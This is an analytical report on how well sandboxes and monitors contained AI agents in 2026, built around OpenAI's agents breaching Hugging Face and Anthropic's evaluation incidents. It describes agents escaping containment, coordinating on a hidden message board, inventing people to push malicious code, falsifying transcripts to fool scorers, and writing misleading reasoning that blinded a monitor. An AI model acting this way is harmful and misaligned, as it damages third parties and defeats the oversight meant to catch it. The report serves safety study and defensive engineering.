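More capable agents reach a laboratory's own security staff faster than release dates suggest. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Employees were already using the company's most capable internal model.

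Agent activity is growing as well. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous work by an agent as one agent workday. The number of agent workdays per researcher has risen from 0.5 to 5.7 a day, or about 46 hours of activity, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. Nobody can follow that much work live, so people must rely on automated monitors or check only a sample. Each hour of agent activity also contains more work to check than an hour of human activity, since METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

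In the spring of 2026 METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

### Days instead of weeks for outside testers

Outside testers give developers a second opinion on a model before release. Some now get days instead of weeks to do this, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Axios does not name the testers who described the shorter windows or say how many releases were affected, so the article is evidence of a problem but doesn't show how widespread it is.

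METR says the runs for one time-horizon evaluation should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, some tasks need fixing, and several people check the results for cheating. A tester with three days would probably have to skip some of the fixes or checks.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get short windows and limited access because the testing is voluntary. They depend on companies for access, he said, and "have to stay on their good side". Some access has become much deeper since then. Besides METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, six of its staff are to get "employee-like" access to the company's premises and researchers, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic also grants this access at its own discretion, and it doesn't help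 a smaller tester that has three days and a usage limit.

Extra days before release would also come too late to prevent some failures. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face intrusion supports his argument.

### Evidence for a slower pace

One argument for a slower pace has weakened since the summer. Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI doubles the pace of its research progress. In August 2026 the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR (2026) had already disputed a similar reassurance in Anthropic's February report, objecting that the staff survey behind it was small and that such surveys are hard to calibrate. In November METR estimated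 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This estimate also calls for caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, METR also acknowledges that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually low. The speed-up is less clear when only released models are counted, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's August statement is no longer good evidence that the pace is moderate, but outsiders cannot verify that the pace has doubled.

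A stronger objection comes from agents' everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict.

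Growth looks faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October, agents' success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at that level of reliability at least doubled in seven months. They still failed too many short tasks to reach 80 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the gain may be due to researchers changing what they asked agents to do.

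Naam's figure is relevant to an employer deciding whether to hand over a job, but the lower success rates matter more for containment because even rare escapes count. Models have also improved fastest on tasks whose outcomes a computer can easily check, and breaking through a barrier is one of those tasks.

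## How well do containment and monitoring work when tested?

A test of an agent can show whether it tries to cross a limit, whether it has the skill to do so, or whether a safeguard stops it. Only the third result measures how well containment or monitoring works. Most of the best-known figures from 2026 describe what agents tried to do when safeguards were missing.

### The 122 runs

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. It left the internet open and switched off the developers' classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

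Ten of 122 runs is 8.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval of about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent.

That average combines very different rates for different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. If AISI had run all seven models equally often and each had kept its own rate, the average would have been about 3.4 per cent.

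The interval is also too narrow because it assumes the runs were independent. One agent left public messages and working accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going out of bounds, although other agents misbehaved with correct instructions.

AISI measured how these models behave on a hard task when little except their training restrains them. The results don't give a failure rate for the sandbox, which is the share of attempted escapes that succeed, because AISI found no attempts. The agents reached the internet through a connection that AISI had deliberately given them. For the same reason, the 122 runs are no evidence that the sandbox is strong. The rule of three would put an upper limit on the failure rate after 122 failed attacks, but it can't be applied to runs without attacks.

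### Testing the barrier itself

SandboxEscapeBench, built by researchers at Oxford and AISI, tests whether models can escape sandboxes in 18 scenarios. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that leading models told to escape often got out of sandboxes with common configuration mistakes but failed in the harder scenarios. The benchmark measures skill against barriers with known faults, so it can't show how often a well-configured sandbox fails.

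The closest evidence to a field result for a containment barrier comes from Anthropic's review of its own records. In evaluations run in its own sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

A result like this depends on how thorough the search was. Anthropic's first search for evaluations with unintended internet access covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Four in 481 million is not a meaningful failure rate, because Anthropic deliberately searched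 broadly and many of the transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking.

A sandbox can also reveal information to an agent it successfully contains. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a test in which the institute placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A test of one agent on one platform can't establish how often this happens, but an agent that can learn who is running it may also be able to work out that it is being tested, which would undermine many of the results below.

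### Sandboxes with a deliberate hole

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports a test of whether an agent will leave a sandbox when leaving is easy. Both authors work at Anthropic, which now runs Siren on new Claude models before deployment.

Siren gives an agent a routine system administration job in a sandbox with an easy-to-find weakness. Something that would help with the job, such as a credential or an imitation internet service, is outside the sandbox. The agent cannot finish some jobs without leaving. The instructions may urge it to search thoroughly or to hurry, but they never permit it to leave. A second, sealed sandbox surrounds the whole setup. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports more than 1,700 scenarios, built from 26 sandboxes and all run without the safeguards in Anthropic's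 products.

The four newest models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) looked outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios. They misused what they found in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent, where misuse means a use that no reasonable reading of the job allows. The misuse rate was 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5.

The researchers then added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the agent's instructions. One rule forbids the agent to use credentials unrelated to its job, and another tells it to stop and report when it lacks access it needs. Depending on the model, this cut the rate at which agents reached outside the sandbox by 68 to 96 per cent. The newest models still reached outside in about 2 per cent of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 did in nearly a quarter, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*.

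*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* rates a written rule at strength 1 because it works only if the agent cooperates. The same six sentences were a good safeguard for one model and a poor one for another. They take almost no effort to add, so an operator who leaves them out gives up a large reduction for no benefit.

Anthropic also tested a tool for reporting weaknesses to the people who run the sandbox, and auto mode, Claude Code's filter for risky commands. The reporting tool lowered the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points. IT之家's *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* reports that with the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode all in place, misuse fell to zero for five models and to 0.1 per cent for Mythos 5.

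Even if a model showed no misuse in the tests, its true misuse rate could be above zero. If each model faced all 1,700 scenarios, the rule of three puts the upper limit on that rate at about 0.18 per cent. But the scenarios are variations on 26 sandboxes, and if only the sandboxes count as independent tests, the limit is about 11 per cent. The right figure lies somewhere between the two. Anthropic had also used Siren to tune auto mode, so the combined result partly reflects the filter's performance on material used to tune it.

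A harder problem is that the models often suspected a test. Sonnet 5.5 raised the possibility in 67 per cent of scenarios. The four newest models did so in 43 to 67 per cent, and the two older ones in 29 and 36 per cent, so the models with the least misuse also suspected a test most often. Anthropic does not know whether they held back because of this suspicion or because of their training, and Infobae also warns that the rates don't estimate how often misuse happens in real use. The comparison of runs with and without the rules is more trustworthy than the rates themselves, provided the added rules did not make the models more suspicious.

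### Would existing safeguards have stopped the incidents?

OpenAI and Anthropic both tested retrospectively whether the safeguards on their own products would have prevented the incidents of 2026. The people who designed the tests already knew what had gone wrong.

OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises computer infrastructure during ExploitGym, the hacking test the company's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face. In a technical report, OpenAI says this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's production system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) instead of the lighter, generic prompts used to evaluate research models. OpenAI gives a similar figure for Codex, its programming agent, and calls the experiments preliminary.

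OpenAI gives neither the starting rate nor the number of runs, so readers can't work out a failure rate from its claim. A hundredfold drop would leave five compromises in every thousand runs if the starting rate were 50 per cent, but one in ten thousand if it were 1 per cent. "Can drop" may also describe the best result rather than the typical one. The claim is still plausible, since Anthropic's six rules also had a large effect.

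OpenAI also replayed records of the incident through auto-review, in which a second model checks an agent's requests for elevated permissions before they take effect. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs or say how often auto-review flags harmless actions, so the result doesn't show how well it distinguishes dangerous actions from harmless ones.

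Anthropic replayed three of its four incidents through auto mode, then reran some of them from the point where auto mode blocked an action to see what the agent did next.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have denied | What the agent did after a block |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried similar actions and met further blocks |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real target |
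| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |

The 7 per cent is far below auto mode's usual catch rate. Anthropic says this happened because the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, and auto mode is instructed to leave the intended parts of such exercises alone. The safeguard worked roughly as designed, but its designers had not foreseen this situation.

The share of actions denied is also a poor guide to whether an attack would succeed. If auto mode denied 66 per cent of actions at random, an agent that could retry would need about three attempts at each step, so the attack would only take longer. Auto mode could deny a much lower share and still stop the attack if it always denied one essential step. Anthropic believes that auto mode would have stopped Mythos 5, whose workarounds were simple, but acknowledges that it did too few reruns to know how often the model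 would have got through. Auto mode also asks the user for approval after three denials in a row, which helps only if a user is watching.

Anthropic's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents almost immediately, but probably because the instructions in each case described an offensive hacking exercise. They would have blocked a harmless run of the same exercise just as fast. Anthropic got better evidence by scoring only the models' actions. Each classifier then flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in every transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet.

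Neither auto mode nor the classifiers run during Anthropic's cyber evaluations, because they flag too much there. The replay results are therefore encouraging for customers, but these safeguards don't protect the evaluations in which the incidents happened. Anthropic says its new blocking classifier for those evaluations reliably catches the behaviour seen in the incidents, but it gives no rate. Engineers built this classifier after the incidents to catch this kind of failure, so a different kind of incident would be a better test.

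### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model usually reads this text along with the actions and looks for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get around security. This may reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. OpenAI found that the models in the Hugging Face incident wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about trying to trick the software that graded them.

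OpenAI claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been ample time to prevent the breach if someone had stopped the run, which no one did after the June 27 alert. OpenAI already had a similar monitoring programme, but it focused on employees' use of coding agents, and the incident began in research workloads. OpenAI is now extending the programme and aims to cover every workload in which a model has access to tools.

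Anthropic's replays show how monitoring can fail even when it is running. One of the company's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident where the model published a malicious software package. Throughout the run, Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, leaving only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

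In another of the incidents, the monitor flagged the internal research model's attack only because the model's reasoning described the harm it was causing. The harm was hard to see from the actions and results alone. Removing the reasoning from every transcript would have let the monitor catch the first incident but made it miss this one. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate whenever either version raises an alarm. That would probably have caught both incidents, but it would also produce more false alarms.

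Monitorability is how well an observer can judge a model's behaviour from its reasoning. It depends on the model as much as on the monitor. Anthropic notes that models do not put all their thinking into words, and Mythos 5 wrote a lot that was misleading. It is uncertain whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote. Anthropic first reported that it did, then withdrew the claim after finding that clearer evidence of a real environment had little effect on the model's actions until that evidence became unambiguous. The answer makes no difference to the monitor, because a sincere mistake and a deliberate lie produce the same text.

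### Results across generations

To show whether safeguards are keeping up, an evaluator would have to test the same safeguard in the same way against several generations of models. The figures that span generations measure how the models behave rather than how well safeguards work. Anthropic put eight models through two simulated scenarios. In one, an agent could not finish a coding job without probing or breaking its sandbox, and in the other, the only solution to a hacking exercise was out of bounds. The last column adds the rate of misuse in Siren.

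| Claude model | Tried to leave the sandbox | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Misuse in Siren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 56% | 21% | |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 27% | |
| Opus 4.7 | 48% | 22% | |
| Opus 4.8 | 35% | 39% | |
| Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% | 25.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 26% | 12% | |
| Opus 5 | 15% | 31% | |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% | 12.7% |
| Four newest models | | | 0.6–1.6% |

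Behaviour improves a great deal in the first column. The second column shows no clear trend, and Mythos 5.1 did worse there than Opus 4.6. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in the coding jobs but misused what it found outside in about one in eight Siren scenarios, so either result alone would be misleading. The absolute rates in the first two columns are probably too high, because an automated auditor adjusted the scenarios as they ran to draw out bad behaviour.

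The closest evidence to a trend in how well a safeguard works comes from Siren, in which Anthropic gave six models the same six rules. With the rules in place, Mythos 5 reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios, and the newest models did so in about 2 per cent or fewer. The rules became more effective because the models became more obedient, or more suspicious.

A barrier or a separate monitor has to work even when the model does not cooperate, and it should do worse against more capable models unless engineers improve it. None of these tests measures how often one well-configured sandbox, or one monitor, fails against successive models. Siren will not provide this measurement, since its sandboxes are weak by design. Kaviani expects models to keep finding unknown flaws even as companies strengthen their systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted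 To Go Rogue* (2026).

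## How long did it take to notice and stop the failures of 2026?

When an agent gets past its containment, the harm depends partly on how long it runs before someone stops it. In the best-documented case of 2026, OpenAI's staff first saw agents using the internet without permission about 55 days before the company contained them. In this case and in Anthropic's, most of the delay came before the people in charge understood they had a problem.

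### OpenAI and Hugging Face, from May to July

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. Times here and later are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents using the internet when they should have no access |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a cyber evaluation and let it continue |
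| July 5 | After an internal service crashes, staff find that agents have taken control of it, and they shut it down |
| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19 | A security tool at OpenAI raises another alert |
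| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and begins containment |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

Containment began 55 days after the first sighting, 23 days after the June alert and 12 days after the agents regained internet access. The 55-day figure is approximate because OpenAI dates the sighting only to around May 26. It also covers several separate groups of agents, so it measures how long a type of behaviour went uncorrected. The intrusion itself was much shorter.

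The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack in July was in training during the weeks when agents had the message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, so leaving the behaviour alone in May may have made the July attack worse.

The agents were first interrupted by accident, when their own activity overloaded the service they were using and it went down late on July 4. The staff who came to restore it discovered the compromise. They had a rebuilt service running early on July 6, with the known flaw closed, and reported the flaw to the software's developer the same day. The repair lasted less than two days, and agents were on the internet again shortly after midnight on July 8.

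### Three days against twelve

Schwartau's time-based rule says that a barrier has to hold for longer than detection and response take together. In July the agents needed about 3 days. They reached the internet at 00:06 on July 8 and first extracted internal data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on July 11. Detection took 11 days, until the alert at 12:03 on July 19, and the response took about one more:

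3 < 11 + 1

OpenAI was therefore about 9 days too slow. If we count instead from July 6, when agents made three failed attempts to reach outside addresses, the protection time and the detection time both grow by a day and a half, so the shortfall is the same.

Even the 11 days involved some luck. The July 19 alert was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and the company says those agents played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Without that alert, OpenAI would probably have learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

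OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted the company again to have them revoked. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its intrusion. This was how OpenAI learned it was responsible, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

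According to OpenAI's log, staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 on July 19, five and a half hours after the alert. By then agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. One agent had created an administrator account at 16:48, and staff deleted it just over eight hours later.

Five and a half hours is quick compared with the previous two months, but it would have been too slow to prevent damage at Hugging Face. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that the agents there went from one compromised machine to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Suppose OpenAI had noticed the first command its agents ran on Hugging Face's machines, at 16:07 on July 11, and had started stopping them five and a half hours later. That would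 have limited the damage, but the agents would already have had cloud credentials and a key to Hugging Face's private network.

The one-day response time also covers only the first measures. On July 20 OpenAI blocked the evaluation and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. It stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25, then found one more version from the same family and shut it down on July 29. The response took 10 days if it is counted up to that last shutdown.

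### The victim noticed first

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion a week before OpenAI knew about it. The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems early on a Saturday. The company cut off their access that Monday, and the last action its investigators recovered was at 14:14, about 58 hours after the first extraction. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, or roughly 160 an hour.

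According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company also used AI for defense. Language models help it sort through security signals, and a combination of those signals exposed the intrusion. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

Safety filters also hindered the investigation. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack records, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model, which they could run on their own machines, and finished the analysis in hours. They say such work would normally take days. A company without such a model ready would have lost more time.

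### Who saw the signs, and who could act

OpenAI employees saw parts of the problem three times before the Hugging Face attack. In May an internal team saw the message board, in June on-call staff traced it to an evaluation, and in July responders found a compromised service. Yet when OpenAI repaired that service, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Some employees therefore recognized the problem much earlier than the people who could have stopped the evaluations for good.

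The June decision is easier to understand than the July one. The alert was for a scan of the internal network, and a hacking evaluation is likely to produce activity that looks like hacking. Staff knew that the agents had set up a message board without being asked, but the activity still appeared to be inside the research environment. OpenAI's report gives no reason for letting the evaluation continue.

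By July 5 the evidence was much stronger, because responders had found an unauthorised account and signs of administrator-level control. They closed the route the agents had used and blocked some related ones, a sensible response to a software flaw. But cyber evaluations resumed two days later, even though agents that had broken into one internal service were likely to try again.

OpenAI says such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognising it can take several specialist teams. This is plausible, because a network specialist may see a scan and a crashed server where an alignment researcher would see agents cooperating to get around a limit. If so, better alarms alone would not have been enough, since two of the three sightings began with an alarm. OpenAI has since begun to specify who can pause an evaluation and when.

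Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the researchers running the evaluation might have connected the signs, but OpenAI's monitoring did not alert them to what the agents were doing.

OpenAI told the public quickly once it knew its own role, but it took longer to publish the details. By July 29, Hugging Face had published a 23-page technical account. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted it with OpenAI's much thinner one. OpenAI's full report came out 37 days after containment began.

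### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined.

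By the afternoon of July 11, about 60 per cent of the messages and files on the board related to Hugging Face. Anyone monitoring the board would have had thousands of chances to notice the attack, whereas an agent working alone might have left one odd transcript among tens of thousands.

OpenAI also had little to do with the end of the attack. Many of the agents stopped at the same time around the start of July 12, and all the main coordinators had finished by that morning. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

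In 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, agents had falsified the record of what they had run, which raises doubts about the records that monitors depend on. The changes the investigators saw were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the evaluation's automated scorer. More skilful tampering would have been harder to find. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless the two reports refer to different logs.

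The investigation did not check how OpenAI detected or responded to the incident. The agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about the models and their behaviour between June 26 and July 13, and almost all the transcripts were from July 7 or later. It excluded the events of May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of safeguards and the company's internal investigation. The dates of the first sighting, the June alert and the July 19 alert therefore rest on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was also advising OpenAI on its response. Hugging Face's records give better support for the dates of the attack itself.

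The team also had to delegate much of the reading to AI models that it describes as often unreliable, which limited what it could learn. This used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although the team says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators and that this affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

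More time clearly helped the investigation. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited the team back twice after the team pointed out gaps in the data, and each time the team substantially revised its findings. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate Anthropic's own incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the incident period.

### Incidents that came to light later

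Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its records and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By July 24 it had found three incidents, each affecting a different organisation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April, so that incident had gone unnoticed for 85 to 114 days, depending on its exact date.

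The table separates the developer's recognition of a failure from the moment the people affected learned about it.

| Case | Started | Developer recognised it | Those affected learned of it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 8, counting from renewed internet access | July 19–20 | By July 13, through Hugging Face's own detection | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
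| Anthropic, first three incidents | April for the earliest | July 24 | From July 27 | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August or later | Unknown | September |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Between late July and August 26 |
| Australian Medicare portal (provisional dates) | June 18 | Unknown | September 10, when the government learned of it | Unknown |

Axios reports that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta and Anthropic each said their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. It gives no other details about Meta's case, so Meta's row is nearly empty. The Australian government took 84 days to find out about the failure involving the portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, if the provisional dates are right.

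Once Anthropic knew of the problem, it moved quickly, beginning to notify the organisations after three days, including a weekend, and publishing after six. But in the earliest case, Anthropic noticed nothing until at least 85 days after the start. Halving the notification time would have saved a day or two, while a monitor that caught the problem within a week would have saved about eleven weeks or more.

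A faster monitor would also have had time to act, since each of Anthropic's runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. No alert led anyone to stop a run. One model gave up its attack after concluding that its target was real, but it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it from points in that transcript. The company suspects the original outcome was lucky.

The fastest intervention came from an outside party, PyPI, a public library of software. Its automatic security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package about an hour after it was published, by which time 15 real systems had run it. PyPI only needed to know that the package was malicious, not that an AI agent had uploaded it. Removing the package did not stop the agent, which had already obtained credentials from one of the 15 systems and used them to get into a security company's database.

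Unlike Hugging Face, the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own detection system, and hundreds of agents were attacking it at once. A smaller target facing a single agent may have much less to notice and fewer people looking.

### No common denominator

The five rows in the table can't give an incident rate because the developers counted different things. In its first search, Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But that total covers runs in which the model might have been able to reach the internet, and a rate for this kind of failure would need the number of runs in which it actually could. OpenAI's 700 attacking agents are even harder to turn into a rate because they shared discoveries and persuaded one another to join, so they are closer to one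 failure than to 700 separate ones.

The disclosures in July and August are also weak evidence on whether failures were becoming more common. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cautions that the announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic, nine days apart, do not establish an industry pattern. Anthropic's incidents had started months earlier, and the company found them together because it went looking after OpenAI's announcement. A list of incidents also leaves out searches that found nothing. METR (2026) reported on August 31 that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

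The detection times have a similar problem. Anthropic's earliest case in the July announcement went unnoticed for about three to four months, until another company's failure prompted a search. If the attack on Hugging Face had happened in October, it could easily have gone unnoticed for six months. The January incident went unnoticed for at least six months, until staff came across it while gathering transcripts for METR. Failures that nobody has found yet are missing from the data, so typical detection times are probably longer than the known cases suggest. There is also some bias in the other direction, because a developer that stops an agent within minutes, before it reaches anyone else's systems, has much less reason to publish the case.

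## Did capability outrun containment, or was known engineering left undone?

Slow detection made the failures of 2026 worse, but it doesn't explain why agents could reach other people's systems. According to the capability explanation, agents now find flaws that the designers of their containers didn't know about. According to the neglect explanation, developers knew how to prevent the failures but didn't do it. If the first is right, developers have to invent better containment or slow down, whereas if the second is right, they can start with measures that security engineers have used for years.

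### Agents that find unknown flaws

The capability explanation starts from the fact that containers are software:

1. A sandbox is software, so it contains flaws that its designers have not found.
2. Engineers can repair only the flaws they know about.
3. Each generation of models is better at finding flaws than the last.
4. A barrier that holds today's agents will therefore fail against later ones, unless engineers find its flaws before the agents do.

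Olson, in *OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face*, points out that virtual machines, network rules and permission systems are all code that people wrote, sometimes with AI's help. OpenAI's account of the July intrusion fits this point, since the company said its agents had found a previously unknown flaw. It also called the incident "unprecedented". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped to investigate the incident, said that focusing only on securing test environments was a "losing battle", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Developers can harden their sandboxes, she said, but "your agents are going to be much more capable in six months".

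The second premise is the weak one. Engineers can't repair a flaw they don't know about, but they can limit the damage by putting another barrier behind it or by keeping anything an agent might misuse out of the sandbox. For example, an agent on a machine with no network device has no network software to attack. The argument is much stronger for agents that need an outside connection, as many useful ones do.

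AISI's cyber tests support the third premise, but in real incidents it is hard to separate models' skill from their persistence. OpenAI's unreleased model published its contest result on GitHub by "hacking its way onto the internet", according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Earlier models had given up at the same restrictions, and they may have lacked either the skill or the persistence to get past them.

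### Work that nobody did

The neglect explanation runs as follows:

1. In most of the incidents, someone had left the internet open by mistake, or staff had seen warning signs and carried on.
2. Security engineers have standard measures against both problems, such as checking a network before a test and stopping a test after an alert.
3. The developers and their contractors could have used those measures at the time.
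4. Preventing most of the incidents therefore required no new research.

The chief executive of Coder, which sells environments for running agents, takes this view in TechRadar. He calls the sandbox escape a "red herring" and argues that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome at Hugging Face. He also concedes that the agents used a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, the only service through which OpenAI let them reach outside the sandbox. His better point is that a proxy like this is a weaker barrier than a limit enforced deeper in the system, and engineers knew that before July.

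Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that security leaders interviewed at the Black Hat conference already knew of agents straying outside test environments, but were surprised that the laboratories lacked the controls to see it in real time. Irregular, the testing company behind several of the misconfigured evaluations, blamed human oversight and defended its containment technology, according to Security Arsenal's *AI Sandbox Escapes at Irregular* (2026).

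Established security practice covers permission as well as containment. Blanchette points out in *Accidental breach* that professional security testing begins with authorisation and a defined scope. In Anthropic's four incidents, none of the prompts stated which systems the model was allowed to attack. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, similarly distinguishes what an agent can reach from what it may do there. In its example, a gym's agent had limits on which service it could call but none on whose reservation it could act on, and a sandbox would not have corrected that.

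Most of these people have something to gain from their conclusions, so the details of the incidents are a better guide. OpenAI looks less careless if nobody could have known about the flaw, and Olson notes that dramatic stories about powerful AI help the leading companies compete for talent and investment. Coder sells sandboxes, and Irregular has a technology to defend.

### Green on OpenAI's agents

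In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptography professor, mostly tries to assess other people's arguments. His account of OpenAI's failure contains evidence for both explanations.

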